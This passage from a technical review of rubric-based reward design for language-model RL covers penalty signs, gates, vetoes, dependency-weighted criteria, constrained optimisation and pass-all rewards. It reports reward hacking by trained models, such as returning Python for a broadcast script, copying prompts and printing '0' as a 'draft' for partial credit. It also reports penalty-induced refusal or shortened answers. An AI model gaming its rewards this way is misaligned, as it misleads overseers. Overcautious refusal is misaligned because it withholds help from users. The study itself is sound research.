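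This is an easy mistake to make. Gunjal and colleagues print two example rubrics, each with a pitfall of weight −1. The negative weight suits the bicarbonate pitfall from the previous section, which describes a fault. But the pitfall in the science rubric says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines how well boric acid dissolves, so a negative weight punishes answers that avoid the fault. In their experiments, they gave pitfalls a positive weight and say they used positive wording. If the printed texts went to the judge unchanged, that weight would suit the boric acid pitfall but reward answers that commit the bicarbonate fault.

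Other developers write the convention into their prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) tells the model that writes negative criteria never to phrase one as a prohibition, because a good response would obey it and lose points. The judge's prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), a large rubric dataset, addresses the risk that the judge reports whether the answer is good instead of whether the criterion is true. Its example is "fails to give the user accurate information", which an accurate answer does not meet. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a "yes" on a negative criterion always means that the fault is present, even if the criterion begins with "does not". Yazdani and colleagues avoid the words "met" and "satisfied" for pitfalls. Their judge answers PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, and the program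 then converts NOT_PRESENT to a 1.

A developer can catch most of these errors before training by scoring a trusted reference answer. The answer should lose no points to any penalty criterion and earn the points for every avoidance criterion. If it does not, a criterion's sign, its wording or the judge is wrong.

### Do heavier penalties change what the model does?

Some rubrics give little weight to faults. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depends on the absence of something undesirable, including factual errors. On HealthBench the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%. They suggest the imbalance arises because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

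When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical prompts, the share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%, mainly because the new answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link to the missing penalties as a correlation and suggest reweighting as a next step.

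In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical part of RubricHub and had a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. Precision here is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against the untrained one.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
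|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Precision and coverage combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The heavier weights hardly changed the length or the precision. The win rate rose by 5.4 points, but on HealthBench it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%, so the results show no clear improvement. One possible reason is that doubling the weights only raises their share of the total from 8.6% to about 16%. The listed faults may also be too specific, since a heavier weight on one fault doesn't penalise padding or errors that no criterion mentions. The last row of the table supports this second explanation, because that reward checks every sentence and needs no list of faults.

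### When the safest answer is to say less

Penalties can also be too heavy. Suppose that a piece of advice is worth $w$ points but raises the probability of a fault with penalty $p$ by $q$. Including it pays only if

$$w > q\,p \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{w}{p}$$

A policy that mentions fluids may drift into other home remedies, including cold baths. If mentioning fluids earns 1 point and suggesting cold baths loses 3, mentioning fluids raises the expected score only if it leads to cold baths less than a third of the time. With a penalty of 11, the limit is 9%. The policy can learn to leave out cold baths, but it may learn more quickly to avoid home care altogether. If the expected penalties for a whole answer exceed the points it is likely to earn, the policy scores best by refusing.

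*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls this "Penalty-Induced Conservatism"; for example, a model may shorten its outputs to avoid penalties. To prevent this, the report makes the strength of the penalty for factual errors depend on the task reward, so that the penalty matches what the model can already do. It also warns that if the penalty depends on the share of false statements, the model can lower that share by adding correct but trivial ones.

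There is little evidence from training, and much of it consists of developers' remarks about their own systems. *RLNVR* (2025), which does not use rubrics, describes a model that responded to several simultaneous penalties by echoing its prompt and other familiar text. The developers cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. They recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below half of the typical positive reward, but the paper gives the total as −0.85 both before and after the cut, so the exact figure is not very reliable. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026), a penalty for unsupported statements led the model to copy its prompt word for word, since copied text is always supported. The developers then added penalties for copying and repetition, and the final model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B.

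Penalizing short answers can backfire. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, rejects such a penalty because it can give an empty output a higher reward than one that transcribes half a page. The report instead reduces the credit for content when the output is too short.

Positive criteria should also lower the scores of answers that leave things out, but only if the judge withholds points for missing content. Fan and Yoon describe an answer to a patient who asks how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent. The answer includes a remark that guidelines vary by region but no schedule, yet the judge credits it with asking where the patient lives. They then took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. With judges like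 these, a cautious answer with little content avoids the penalties and keeps many of the points.

Ryu and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, although it concerns their precision score, not penalty criteria. When they averaged precision and coverage, the trained model reached a precision of 55.3% and covered 26.2% of the rubric. With the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low, precision was 53.2% and coverage 32.5%. Under the average, the model could make up for leaving things out by making fewer unnecessary or incorrect statements. Under the harmonic mean, an empty answer gets a reward of zero because it has no coverage.

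## When should one failed criterion cancel the reward?

If the reward is the harmonic mean of two scores, it is zero whenever either score is zero. A gate also sets the reward to zero, but only when an answer fails a criterion that the developer considers critical. The other criteria stay in an ordinary weighted sum.

### Multiplying by the critical verdicts

Let $R$ be the weighted sum, $K$ the set of critical criteria and $v_j$ the verdict on criterion $j$. A hard gate pays

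$$R_{\text{gate}} = R \cdot \prod_{j \in K} v_j$$

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so one critical failure cancels the reward, and an answer with no critical failures keeps its weighted sum. The table applies this to the four answers to the fever question, with urgent care (C) as the only critical criterion. The last column replaces the gate with a very heavy weight on C. Advantages are in brackets.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate on C | Weight of 9 on C |
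|---|---|---|---|
| 1: C | 0.5 (−1.00) | 0.5 (+0.09) | 0.64 (0.00) |
| 2: A, B, D | 0.5 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.66) | 0.36 (−1.63) |
| 3: C, A, B, D, N | 0.7 (+1.00) | 0.7 (+0.79) | 0.79 (+0.82) |
| 4: C, A | 0.7 (+1.00) | 0.7 (+0.79) | 0.79 (+0.82) |

The gate breaks the tie between the first two answers in favor of the one that mentions urgent care. Answers 3 and 4 still tie, because a gate on C does not depend on the cold bath.

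A gate also changes how strongly training rewards the other criteria. If the verdicts are independent and $p_j$ is the probability of a "yes" on criterion $j$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{gate}}] = p_C \cdot \frac{5 + 2p_A + 2p_B + p_D - 3p_N}{10}$$

Under the weighted sum, the incentive to explain the thermometer was always 0.2. It is now $0.2\,p_C$, so a policy that mentions urgent care in one answer out of ten gets a tenth of the previous incentive. The incentive to mention urgent care was 0.5 and now equals the whole fraction, which rises to 0.9 if the policy includes each of the three extras 80% of the time and never recommends a cold bath. Training therefore concentrates on the critical criterion first, especially when the policy's answers are otherwise good.

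Multiplying by zero cancels penalties as well as rewards, which is a problem when penalties are large. With a penalty of 6 for the cold bath, an answer that recommends both urgent care and the bath scores −0.1, and the policy could raise that to 0 by leaving out urgent care. A developer who combines gates with heavy penalties should give failing answers a fixed score below the lowest passing score.

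### A dominant weight instead of a gate

A weighted sum can produce the same ordering if the critical criterion outweighs everything else. The worst answer that mentions urgent care also recommends a cold bath, and the best one that doesn't covers all three extras. The weight of C must therefore satisfy

$$w_C - 3 > 2 + 2 + 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_C > 8$$

In the table, the four answers receive nearly the same advantages with a weight of 9 as with the gate. A developer who sees only mixed groups like this one could conclude that the two rules are interchangeable.

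The gate and the dominant weight differ when every answer in a group omits the advice to seek urgent care. The gate gives all the answers zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. The dominant weight still gives partial credit for the extras, so the policy receives full-sized updates towards better advice on thermometers and fluids, in answers that still omit what the parent most needs to know. These updates may be harmless, or even useful if the policy is about to start including the missing advice.

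Adding optional criteria weakens a dominant weight, just as it weakens a penalty. For example, adding a criterion worth 2 points raises the threshold from 8 to 10. Such additions don't affect a gate.

### A gate in emergency medicine

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) applies a hard gate in a simulated emergency department, where a model uses 24 software tools to look up records, place orders and arrange transfers. The benchmark has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of them safety-critical. A run that fails any safety-critical criterion scores zero. Every other run scores the share of criteria it meets. Many of the safety-critical criteria forbid an action, such as ordering a blood thinner when the patient may have a tear in the aorta. Dent argues that in emergency medicine, otherwise competent work cannot make up for a lethal error.

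The models in the test routinely met 10 of a task's 11 criteria but scored zero because the one they failed was safety-critical. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one critical criterion in 27.5% of its runs and averaged a reward of 0.634. GPT-5.4 did so in 34.0% of its runs and averaged 0.546. Dividing each average by the share of runs with no critical failure gives 0.87 and 0.83, so those runs usually scored well.

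The gate is hardest to pass on long tasks. On workflows with many steps, the models often met 40% to 60% of the criteria but almost never passed the gate. Each additional critical criterion adds another chance to fail. If failures are independent, a model that meets each of ten critical criteria with 95% probability meets them all in only 60% of runs.

Dent has not trained a model on this reward and warns against using it for training unchanged. One reason is a pilot with ten added tasks in which the right decision is to hold back. The models met 92.9% of the criteria over 60 runs, and Dent expects that training on criteria this easy to meet would teach a model to avoid the listed mistakes without improving its clinical judgment. GRPO removes part of this risk, because credit that every answer earns cancels out. But the formula counts a safety-critical criterion twice, in the gate and in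 the share of criteria met, so it still rewards compliance when only some answers comply.

### Vetoes against exploits

Developers also use gates to stop a policy from exploiting a badly written rubric. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the judge finds that the policy has met a criterion only superficially, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one against the exploit. The reward is the share of criteria met, multiplied by the verdicts on these anti-exploit criteria.

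In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script rather than a programming script, and any answer that failed it scored zero.

Li and colleagues also tried putting the new criteria into the average, where success on other criteria could make up for an exploit. They ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Base without a second part of their method, which sharpens vague criteria.

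| Reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (strict score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-exploit criteria in the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Anti-exploit criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, no reference answer for the judge | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto beats averaging on all three benchmarks, though by small margins. In the last row, the judge had no reference answer and was much worse at recognizing exploits. People agreed with 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had a reference answer. The resulting model scored lower on two of the benchmarks than the one trained on the original rubric. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a veto makes a correct criterion more effective and a mistaken one more harmful. They cite earlier successes with similar vetoes, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).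 But the rule-based veto that Huang and colleagues tested against *Focal Reward* did worse than equal weights for all three of their models.

### A veto that pays nothing for compliance

The gates described so far cancel the entire reward. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, cancel only the component that caused the exploit. They train image generators with three rewards: a model of human preferences, a checklist for requested content and another for unwanted additions. After a first round of training, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the user had asked for another style. Both presumably raised the preference model's score.

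They wrote a detector for each trick. If $z$ is an image's preference score after normalization, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a violation and 0 otherwise, the veto replaces $z$ with

$$\bar z = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0)$$

If a well-liked image with $z = 1.2$ contains garbled text, the veto lowers its score to 0. An image with $z = -0.5$ and the same flaw keeps its score, whereas multiplying by zero would raise it to 0. The other two rewards still count in full.

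Under an additive rule, an image without garbled text gains the same amount whether it is beautiful or dreadful. With the veto, passing the detectors only lets an image keep a positive preference score, so an image without a positive score gains nothing by passing. The generator therefore can't make up for poor images by satisfying the detectors.

Ban and colleagues compared both designs using FLUX.2, an open image generator. The figures show how often each trained model beat the untrained one, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Their two preference models were PickScore, which is public, and one they trained on about five million votes.

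| Reward | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors as a fourth additive reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Detectors as a one-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |

The veto is clearly better than the additive reward, and using GPT-5.4 as a second judge gave the same result. But the veto did not give a higher win rate than using no detectors with either preference model. Each result comes from a single training run, so a one-point difference means little. The veto did change what the model was good at, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% without detectors. Averaging the weights of the two models produced a better model than either, with win rates of 66.0% and 62.6%.

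### Two half-met essentials

Hard gates need a yes-or-no verdict, and a developer with graded verdicts has to decide what counts as failure. Yu and colleagues label every criterion essential or additional and multiply the weighted sum by a mask. If $\tilde s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ after stretching within the group, the mask is

$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential criterion has } \tilde s_k < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria have } 0.5 \le \tilde s_k < 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

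An answer may half-meet one essential criterion but not two. A second mask gives zero to answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

The combination with stretching can produce odd results. Suppose that two essential criteria measure how accurately the answer transcribes text, and the group contains three answers:

| Answer | Original scores | Stretched scores | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
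| X | 0.99 and 0.92 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.93 and 0.93 | 0 |
| Z | 0.92 and 0.99 | 0.5 and 1 | 1 |

Y has the best average but gets zero reward because it scores slightly below the group's best answer on both criteria. X and Z each have only one clearly weaker score, so the mask doesn't cancel their rewards. Using the original scores unchanged would not fix this, because all three answers would have two scores below 1 and get zero. The rule needs a full-credit threshold below 1, such as 0.95, applied before any stretching.

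Yu and colleagues' results don't show whether the mask helps, because their ablations test the judge but not the aggregation rule. Their main experiment compares the whole method with rewarding only the final answer. The method raises the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

### Soft gates between related criteria

Often a failure should cancel only the credit that depends on it. If an answer misreads a blood test, the conclusion it draws from that test deserves little credit, but its advice on stretching may still be fine. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents GEAR, a method that builds such dependencies into the reward.

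Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and draws links from "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them. The links must not form loops. Each type of link has a retention factor, which is the share of the child's credit that an answer keeps if it fails the parent.

| Link | Meaning | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | the child has some value without the parent | 0.6 |
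| Strong prerequisite | the child has little value without the parent | 0.2 |
| Activation | the child applies only if the parent holds | 0 |

The judge gives each criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met. GEAR starts with the criteria that have no parents, for which the adjusted probability $q_i$ equals $p_i$. It then works down the links with the formula

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \left(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

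where $\lambda_{ji}$ is the retention factor of the link from $j$ to $i$. The factor in brackets is 1 if the answer certainly meets the parent and $\lambda_{ji}$ if it certainly doesn't. The reward is an ordinary weighted sum in which $q_i$ replaces the verdict.

One of the method's own examples comes from a medical rubric. The parent criterion is explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal, and the child is concluding that low potassium is probably not the main cause of the symptoms. Suppose the judge gives the parent a probability of 0.3 and the child 0.9. The link is a strong prerequisite, so the child's adjusted probability is

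$$0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.9 \times 0.44 \approx 0.40$$

With equal weights, the two criteria together earn 0.35, compared with 0.60 in a flat sum. A hard gate that treated the parent's 0.3 as a failure would remove the child's credit and leave a total of 0.15. If the judge raised the parent's probability to 0.8, the child's would rise to 0.76. A weak link would give the child 0.65 when the parent is at 0.3 and 0.83 when it is at 0.8, while an activation link would give it 0.27 and 0.72.

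The same formula applies to penalties, which can let an unsafe answer go unpenalized. The instructions for drawing links include an activation link whose parent criterion is mentioning that the patient is pregnant and whose child is a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the judge checks the parent against the answer, as it does with other criteria, an answer that recommends the drug and never mentions the pregnancy gets no penalty. The condition should depend on the prompt, because the patient is pregnant whether or not the answer mentions it.

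Lv and colleagues trained two models with the same data, rubrics and judge, changing only the aggregation. Qwen3-8B judged the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the finished models on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The table gives the averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Links as hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
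| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Flat sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The standard deviations for the hard gates, the flat sum and GEAR are between 0.4 and 0.7 points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The order also stayed the same when other judges scored the models, including GPT-4.1 for the medical answers and Gemini for the legal ones. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the flat sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

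A developer can get more than half of the improvement over the flat sum without a new formula by writing the condition into the child criterion, e.g. "concludes that low potassium is unlikely after explaining that the level is normal", and still adding up the scores. The links also have to be correct. When they were randomly rewired, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.6, slightly less than with no links.

### What the hard-gate result means

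In this baseline, a failed parent removes the credit or penalty of its children and leaves the rest of the reward alone, whereas the gates of Dent and of Li and colleagues veto the whole answer. The 64.0 therefore doesn't show that hard gates in general are worse than sums.

The hard-gating baseline also seems to have been unusually harsh. Lv and colleagues measured how much of a child's score each method kept when the judge gave both parent and child at least 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the whole score unless another parent had failed or the parent had lost its own credit because a criterion above it failed. But hard gating kept only 19% on average, even though 70% of dependent criteria have just one parent. GEAR kept only 27%. In a separate set of human-labeled cases, hard gating kept 23% and GEAR kept 65%.

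Another experiment made GEAR stricter by raising all its retention factors to a power. At the fourth power, the factors fall to 0.13, 0.002 and 0, so the children of a failed parent earn almost no credit. This version still averaged 68.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, four points more than the hard gates. It multiplies by the parent's probability, whereas the hard gates make a yes-or-no decision, so much of the damage from hard gates may come from turning uncertain verdicts into a yes or no.

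### When the judge raises a false alarm

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose all four answers in a new fever group mention urgent care and deserve scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The last one recommends a cold bath. The judge overlooks the mention of urgent care in the first answer and fails it on C.

| | True score | Weighted sum after the error | Gate after the error |
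|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Its advantage | +1.34 | −0.51 | −1.45 |

Both rules now discourage the best answer, but the weighted sum still ranks it above the answer with the cold bath, while the gate ranks it last. The risk of wrongly canceling a reward also grows with the number of gates. If the judge wrongly fails each critical criterion 5% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect answer to a rubric with five gates loses its entire reward in 23% of cases.

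A judge can also wrongly pass a critical criterion, in which case the gate lets a dangerous answer through. Dent re-examined 44 criteria by checking the record of what the model had done in each run. The judge's verdict differed from the record in 63 of 264 cases. In 46 of these, the judge had credited the model with actions that didn't appear in the record, including five of the six disagreements on safety-critical criteria. Where a program can check a critical criterion, such as whether the model placed an order, it makes sense to base the gate on that check instead of the judge's verdict.

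A software bug can make a required criterion impossible to meet, so that every run on the task scores zero, however good it is. Dent found six bugs in an earlier version of *HealthCraft*, one of which had this effect on some safety-critical criteria. After Dent fixed them, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude's fell from 0.730 to 0.634. Dent fixed all six bugs together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

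### When every answer fails

A gate also removes the differences in reward between failing answers, which a weak policy most needs in order to learn. If the policy passes the gate in 5% of its answers, 44% of groups of 16 contain no passing answer, and those groups produce no update. Training on the multi-step workflows in *HealthCraft* would have this problem, because runs that met 40% of the criteria and runs that met 60% would both score zero.

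One remedy is to let failing answers keep a fraction $\alpha$ of their score:

$$R_\alpha = R \cdot \left(\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\, v_C\right)$$

A retention factor $\alpha$ multiplies the whole reward when an answer fails the critical criterion. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the hard gate, and setting it to 1 gives the weighted sum. In the fever rubric, the best failing answer has a weighted sum of 0.5 and the worst passing one has 0.2, so any $\alpha$ below 0.4 keeps every failing answer below every passing one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, Answer 2 scores 0.1. If all answers fail, the common factor cancels in GRPO, and the group produces the same update as under the weighted sum. Training may then improve other parts of the answers while they still omit urgent care, as it does with a dominant weight.

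The choice of training prompts also matters. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of eight answers from the untrained model scored zero on an essential criterion. This left 9,551 of the 38,870 prompts in their smallest dataset. The filter removes prompts on which essential failures are unlikely, but it keeps those on which every answer fails. A developer using a strict gate would also want to remove or postpone the prompts on which every answer fails.

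### Who decides what is critical?

In most of these systems, a language model chooses the gates. In Yu and colleagues' system, several frontier models propose the essential criteria, and another step merges the proposals. Qwen3-8B draws GEAR's links, and when people checked 180 of them, 91.7% were valid. The check could not detect missing links because it covered only those the model had drawn. In *CARE*, the judge creates new vetoes during training, with nobody reviewing each one before it takes effect.

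A criterion can also be critical for one prompt and irrelevant for another. For example, photorealism is desirable in a portrait photo but a fault in a cartoon. Ban and colleagues therefore have a model decide in advance which detectors apply to each prompt. When they applied all the detectors to every prompt, the win rate with their own preference model fell from 63.5% to 55.9%, though it hardly changed with PickScore.

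A failed criterion should cancel the reward if the answer would be unacceptable even when excellent in every other respect, which is the same test ELECTRE uses to set a veto threshold. The urgent-care criterion probably meets this test, but the cold-bath criterion does so less clearly. A gate on N would give Answer 3, which tells the parent to seek urgent care, the same zero as Answer 2, which doesn't. Many developers would find that too harsh and keep the cold bath as a penalty. A criterion that is very important but doesn't meet the test can have a large weight instead of a gate.

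### A limit on the failure rate

Dent compares the *HealthCraft* gate to a constrained Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions with limits on certain undesirable outcomes, which Eitan Altman described in a 1999 book. But while the gate prevents other criteria from making up for a failure within the same answer, it doesn't limit how often a policy fails, so better answers elsewhere can still make up for failing ones. Suppose one policy fails the gate in 20% of its answers and scores 1.0 on the rest, while another always passes and scores 0.7. The first averages 0.8, so training favors it despite its critical failures.

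Constrained optimization puts the limit on the policy. The developer chooses the highest acceptable failure rate $d$ and maximizes the expected reward subject to it:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{critical failure}) \le d$$

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose size, or price, training adjusts. An answer earns $R - \lambda$ if it fails the critical criterion and $R$ if it passes. After each batch, with $\hat F$ as the observed failure rate and $\eta$ as a step size, the price changes to

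$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat F - d)\right)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the failure rate is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the first policy's failing answers would earn 0.5 without a gate, its average reward is $0.9 - 0.2\lambda$, and the second policy scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. With a limit of 1%, a step size of 2 and $\lambda$ starting at zero, this takes three batches.

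A learned penalty has two advantages over a gate. The developer sets a tolerable failure rate, which is easier to discuss with a doctor or a regulator than a number of points. Failing answers can also still receive different rewards, so the policy can learn from them. *Baichuan-M3* also has a penalty that adapts during training, but it responds to the task reward rather than a target failure rate. The experiments in this section compare gates with sums or softer gates, not with a learned penalty of this kind, so the case for using one in rubric training is still theoretical.

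A limit on the average failure rate permits some failures by design, and it does not distinguish a policy that fails rarely on every prompt from one that always fails on a few. On those few prompts, every answer receives the same penalty, so it cancels in GRPO and has no effect. If these prompts keep the failure rate above the limit, the penalty keeps rising and increasingly outweighs the rest of the reward on the other prompts.

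An unreliable judge can have the same effect. If the limit $d$ is 1% and the judge wrongly fails 3% of good answers, even a faultless policy exceeds the limit. The penalty weight $\lambda$ then keeps growing, until training responds to little except the judge's mistakes. A developer should therefore measure the judge's false-alarm rate before choosing $d$, and put an upper bound on $\lambda$.

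## What happens when reward is paid only for passing everything?

Where a gate treats a few criteria as critical, a pass-all rule treats all of them that way, so an answer that misses one small detail earns as little as an empty one. If each verdict $v_j$ is 1 for good behavior and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

A threshold rule gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets at least a share $\tau$ of the criteria. Pass-all is the threshold rule with $\tau = 1$, and lower values of $\tau$ are more lenient. The minimum rule, which uses the lowest verdict as the reward, is the same as pass-all when all verdicts are yes or no.

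The table applies pass-all and a threshold of 80% to the fever rubric, counting the absence of a cold bath as a fifth criterion.

| Answer | Criteria met | Pass-all | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent care, no cold bath | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | thermometer, aspirin, fluids, no cold bath | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | urgent care, thermometer, aspirin, fluids | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | urgent care, thermometer, no cold bath | 0 | 0 |

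Under pass-all, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from this group. Graded verdicts and the minimum rule would not help, because each answer fails at least one criterion completely. The threshold does produce an update, but it reinforces the answer that never mentions urgent care and the one that recommends a cold bath, and it discourages Answer 4, which is arguably the best of the four. A threshold allows compensation again, because passing any four criteria can make up for failing the fifth.

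### How often an answer passes

If the policy meets each of $n$ independent criteria with probability $p$, an answer passes with probability $p^n$. A group of $G$ answers then contains no pass with probability

$$\left(1 - p^n\right)^G$$

| Criteria | Pass rate on each | Answers that meet all | Groups of eight with no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 5 | 70% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% | 80% |
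| 20 | 70% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% |

With ten criteria and a 70% pass rate on each, four fifths of the computation spent on sampling and judging answers produces no update. Cutting the rubric to five criteria or raising the pass rate to 90% eliminates most of this waste.

Correlation between the criteria also makes passes more common. Suppose half of the policy's answers are careful and meet each criterion 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and meet each one 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, and the correlation between any two criteria is only 0.19, but 17% of answers now pass and only 21% of groups contain no pass.

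The correlation helps less if it arises because some prompts are harder than others. If the policy meets each criterion 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones, 3% of groups on easy prompts and 99% on hard ones contain no passing answer. Overall, about half of the groups produce no update, and nearly all of those are on the hard prompts, where the policy has most to learn. If two criteria conflict, no answer can pass.

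Rewards can be this sparse in actual training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries. When the model was rewarded only for getting a relevant document into the top results, rewards differed within 6.5% of groups. With a reward that combined several retrieval measures, they differed within 41.4%.

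### What the rule gains

Under a pass-all reward, meeting other criteria cannot compensate for failing one. As in a conjunctive group, the incentive to meet one criterion also grows as the policy gets better at the others. With ten independent criteria, the expected reward rises by 0.04 per unit increase in the pass rate on one criterion if the policy meets each of the others 70% of the time, and by 0.63 if it meets each of them 95% of the time. When the reward is the fraction of criteria met, this rate is always 0.1.

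An invented example shows how this affects the advantages in GRPO. The eight answers in a group meet 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 4 of ten criteria. The mixed reward is the average of the pass-all reward and the fraction of criteria met.

| Criteria met | Fraction | Pass-all | Mixed | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.39 | +2.65 | +2.49 | +1.00 |
| 9 | +0.83 | −0.38 | +0.06 | +1.00 |
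| 8 | +0.28 | −0.38 | −0.17 | +1.00 |
| 7 | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.83 | −0.38 | −0.61 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −1.94 | −0.38 | −1.05 | −1.00 |

All four rules favor the complete answer. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met also reinforces answers with one or two failures, including the text that caused those failures. Pass-all avoids this, but it discourages an answer that meets nine criteria as much as one that meets four. It also gives no reward to an answer that deserves to pass if the judge gets one verdict wrong.

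Pass-all suits tasks in which one mistake spoils the result. A file that another program must read is useless if it breaks a single formatting rule, but advice on a baby's fever is still valuable if it doesn't mention fluids. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trains models on Sudoku puzzles shown as images and rewards only a completely correct grid, apart from a term for correct formatting. The developers also tried rewarding partly correct grids, but this reinforced solutions that satisfied local constraints while violating global ones.

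Models can also exploit partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write code in many programming languages, gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters a reward of 1 for a Lua program that passed all tests. In one experiment, the model also earned 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output. The reward from partial credit grew faster than the reward from correct programs, and the model often called its answer a "draft" and ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". It ended up with lower scores for full solutions. A flat reward for running is easier to exploit than a fraction of specific criteria, so this is weaker evidence against fractional rubric rewards.

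### Experiments on following instructions

He, Li and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *AdvancedIF*, a Meta benchmark for complex instructions. They trained Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards: all-or-nothing, the fraction of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations in three categories and counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

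| Reward | Complex single prompts (7.4 criteria on average) | Instructions from earlier turns (6.1) | System prompts (9.8) | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

He and colleagues conclude that stricter rewards work better, with the mixed reward falling between the all-or-nothing and fractional ones. But the mixed reward's three scores average 52.8, which is below the fractional reward's average. The reported average of 55.7 is the same as the score in the first column. The fractional reward's results are also odd, with a loss of 11 points in the first category and a gain of 13 in the second. If the scores for these two categories were swapped by mistake, the corrected pattern would look much more like that of the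 other runs. Such a mistake would not affect the averages for the all-or-nothing and fractional rewards, which would still differ by 4.5 points.

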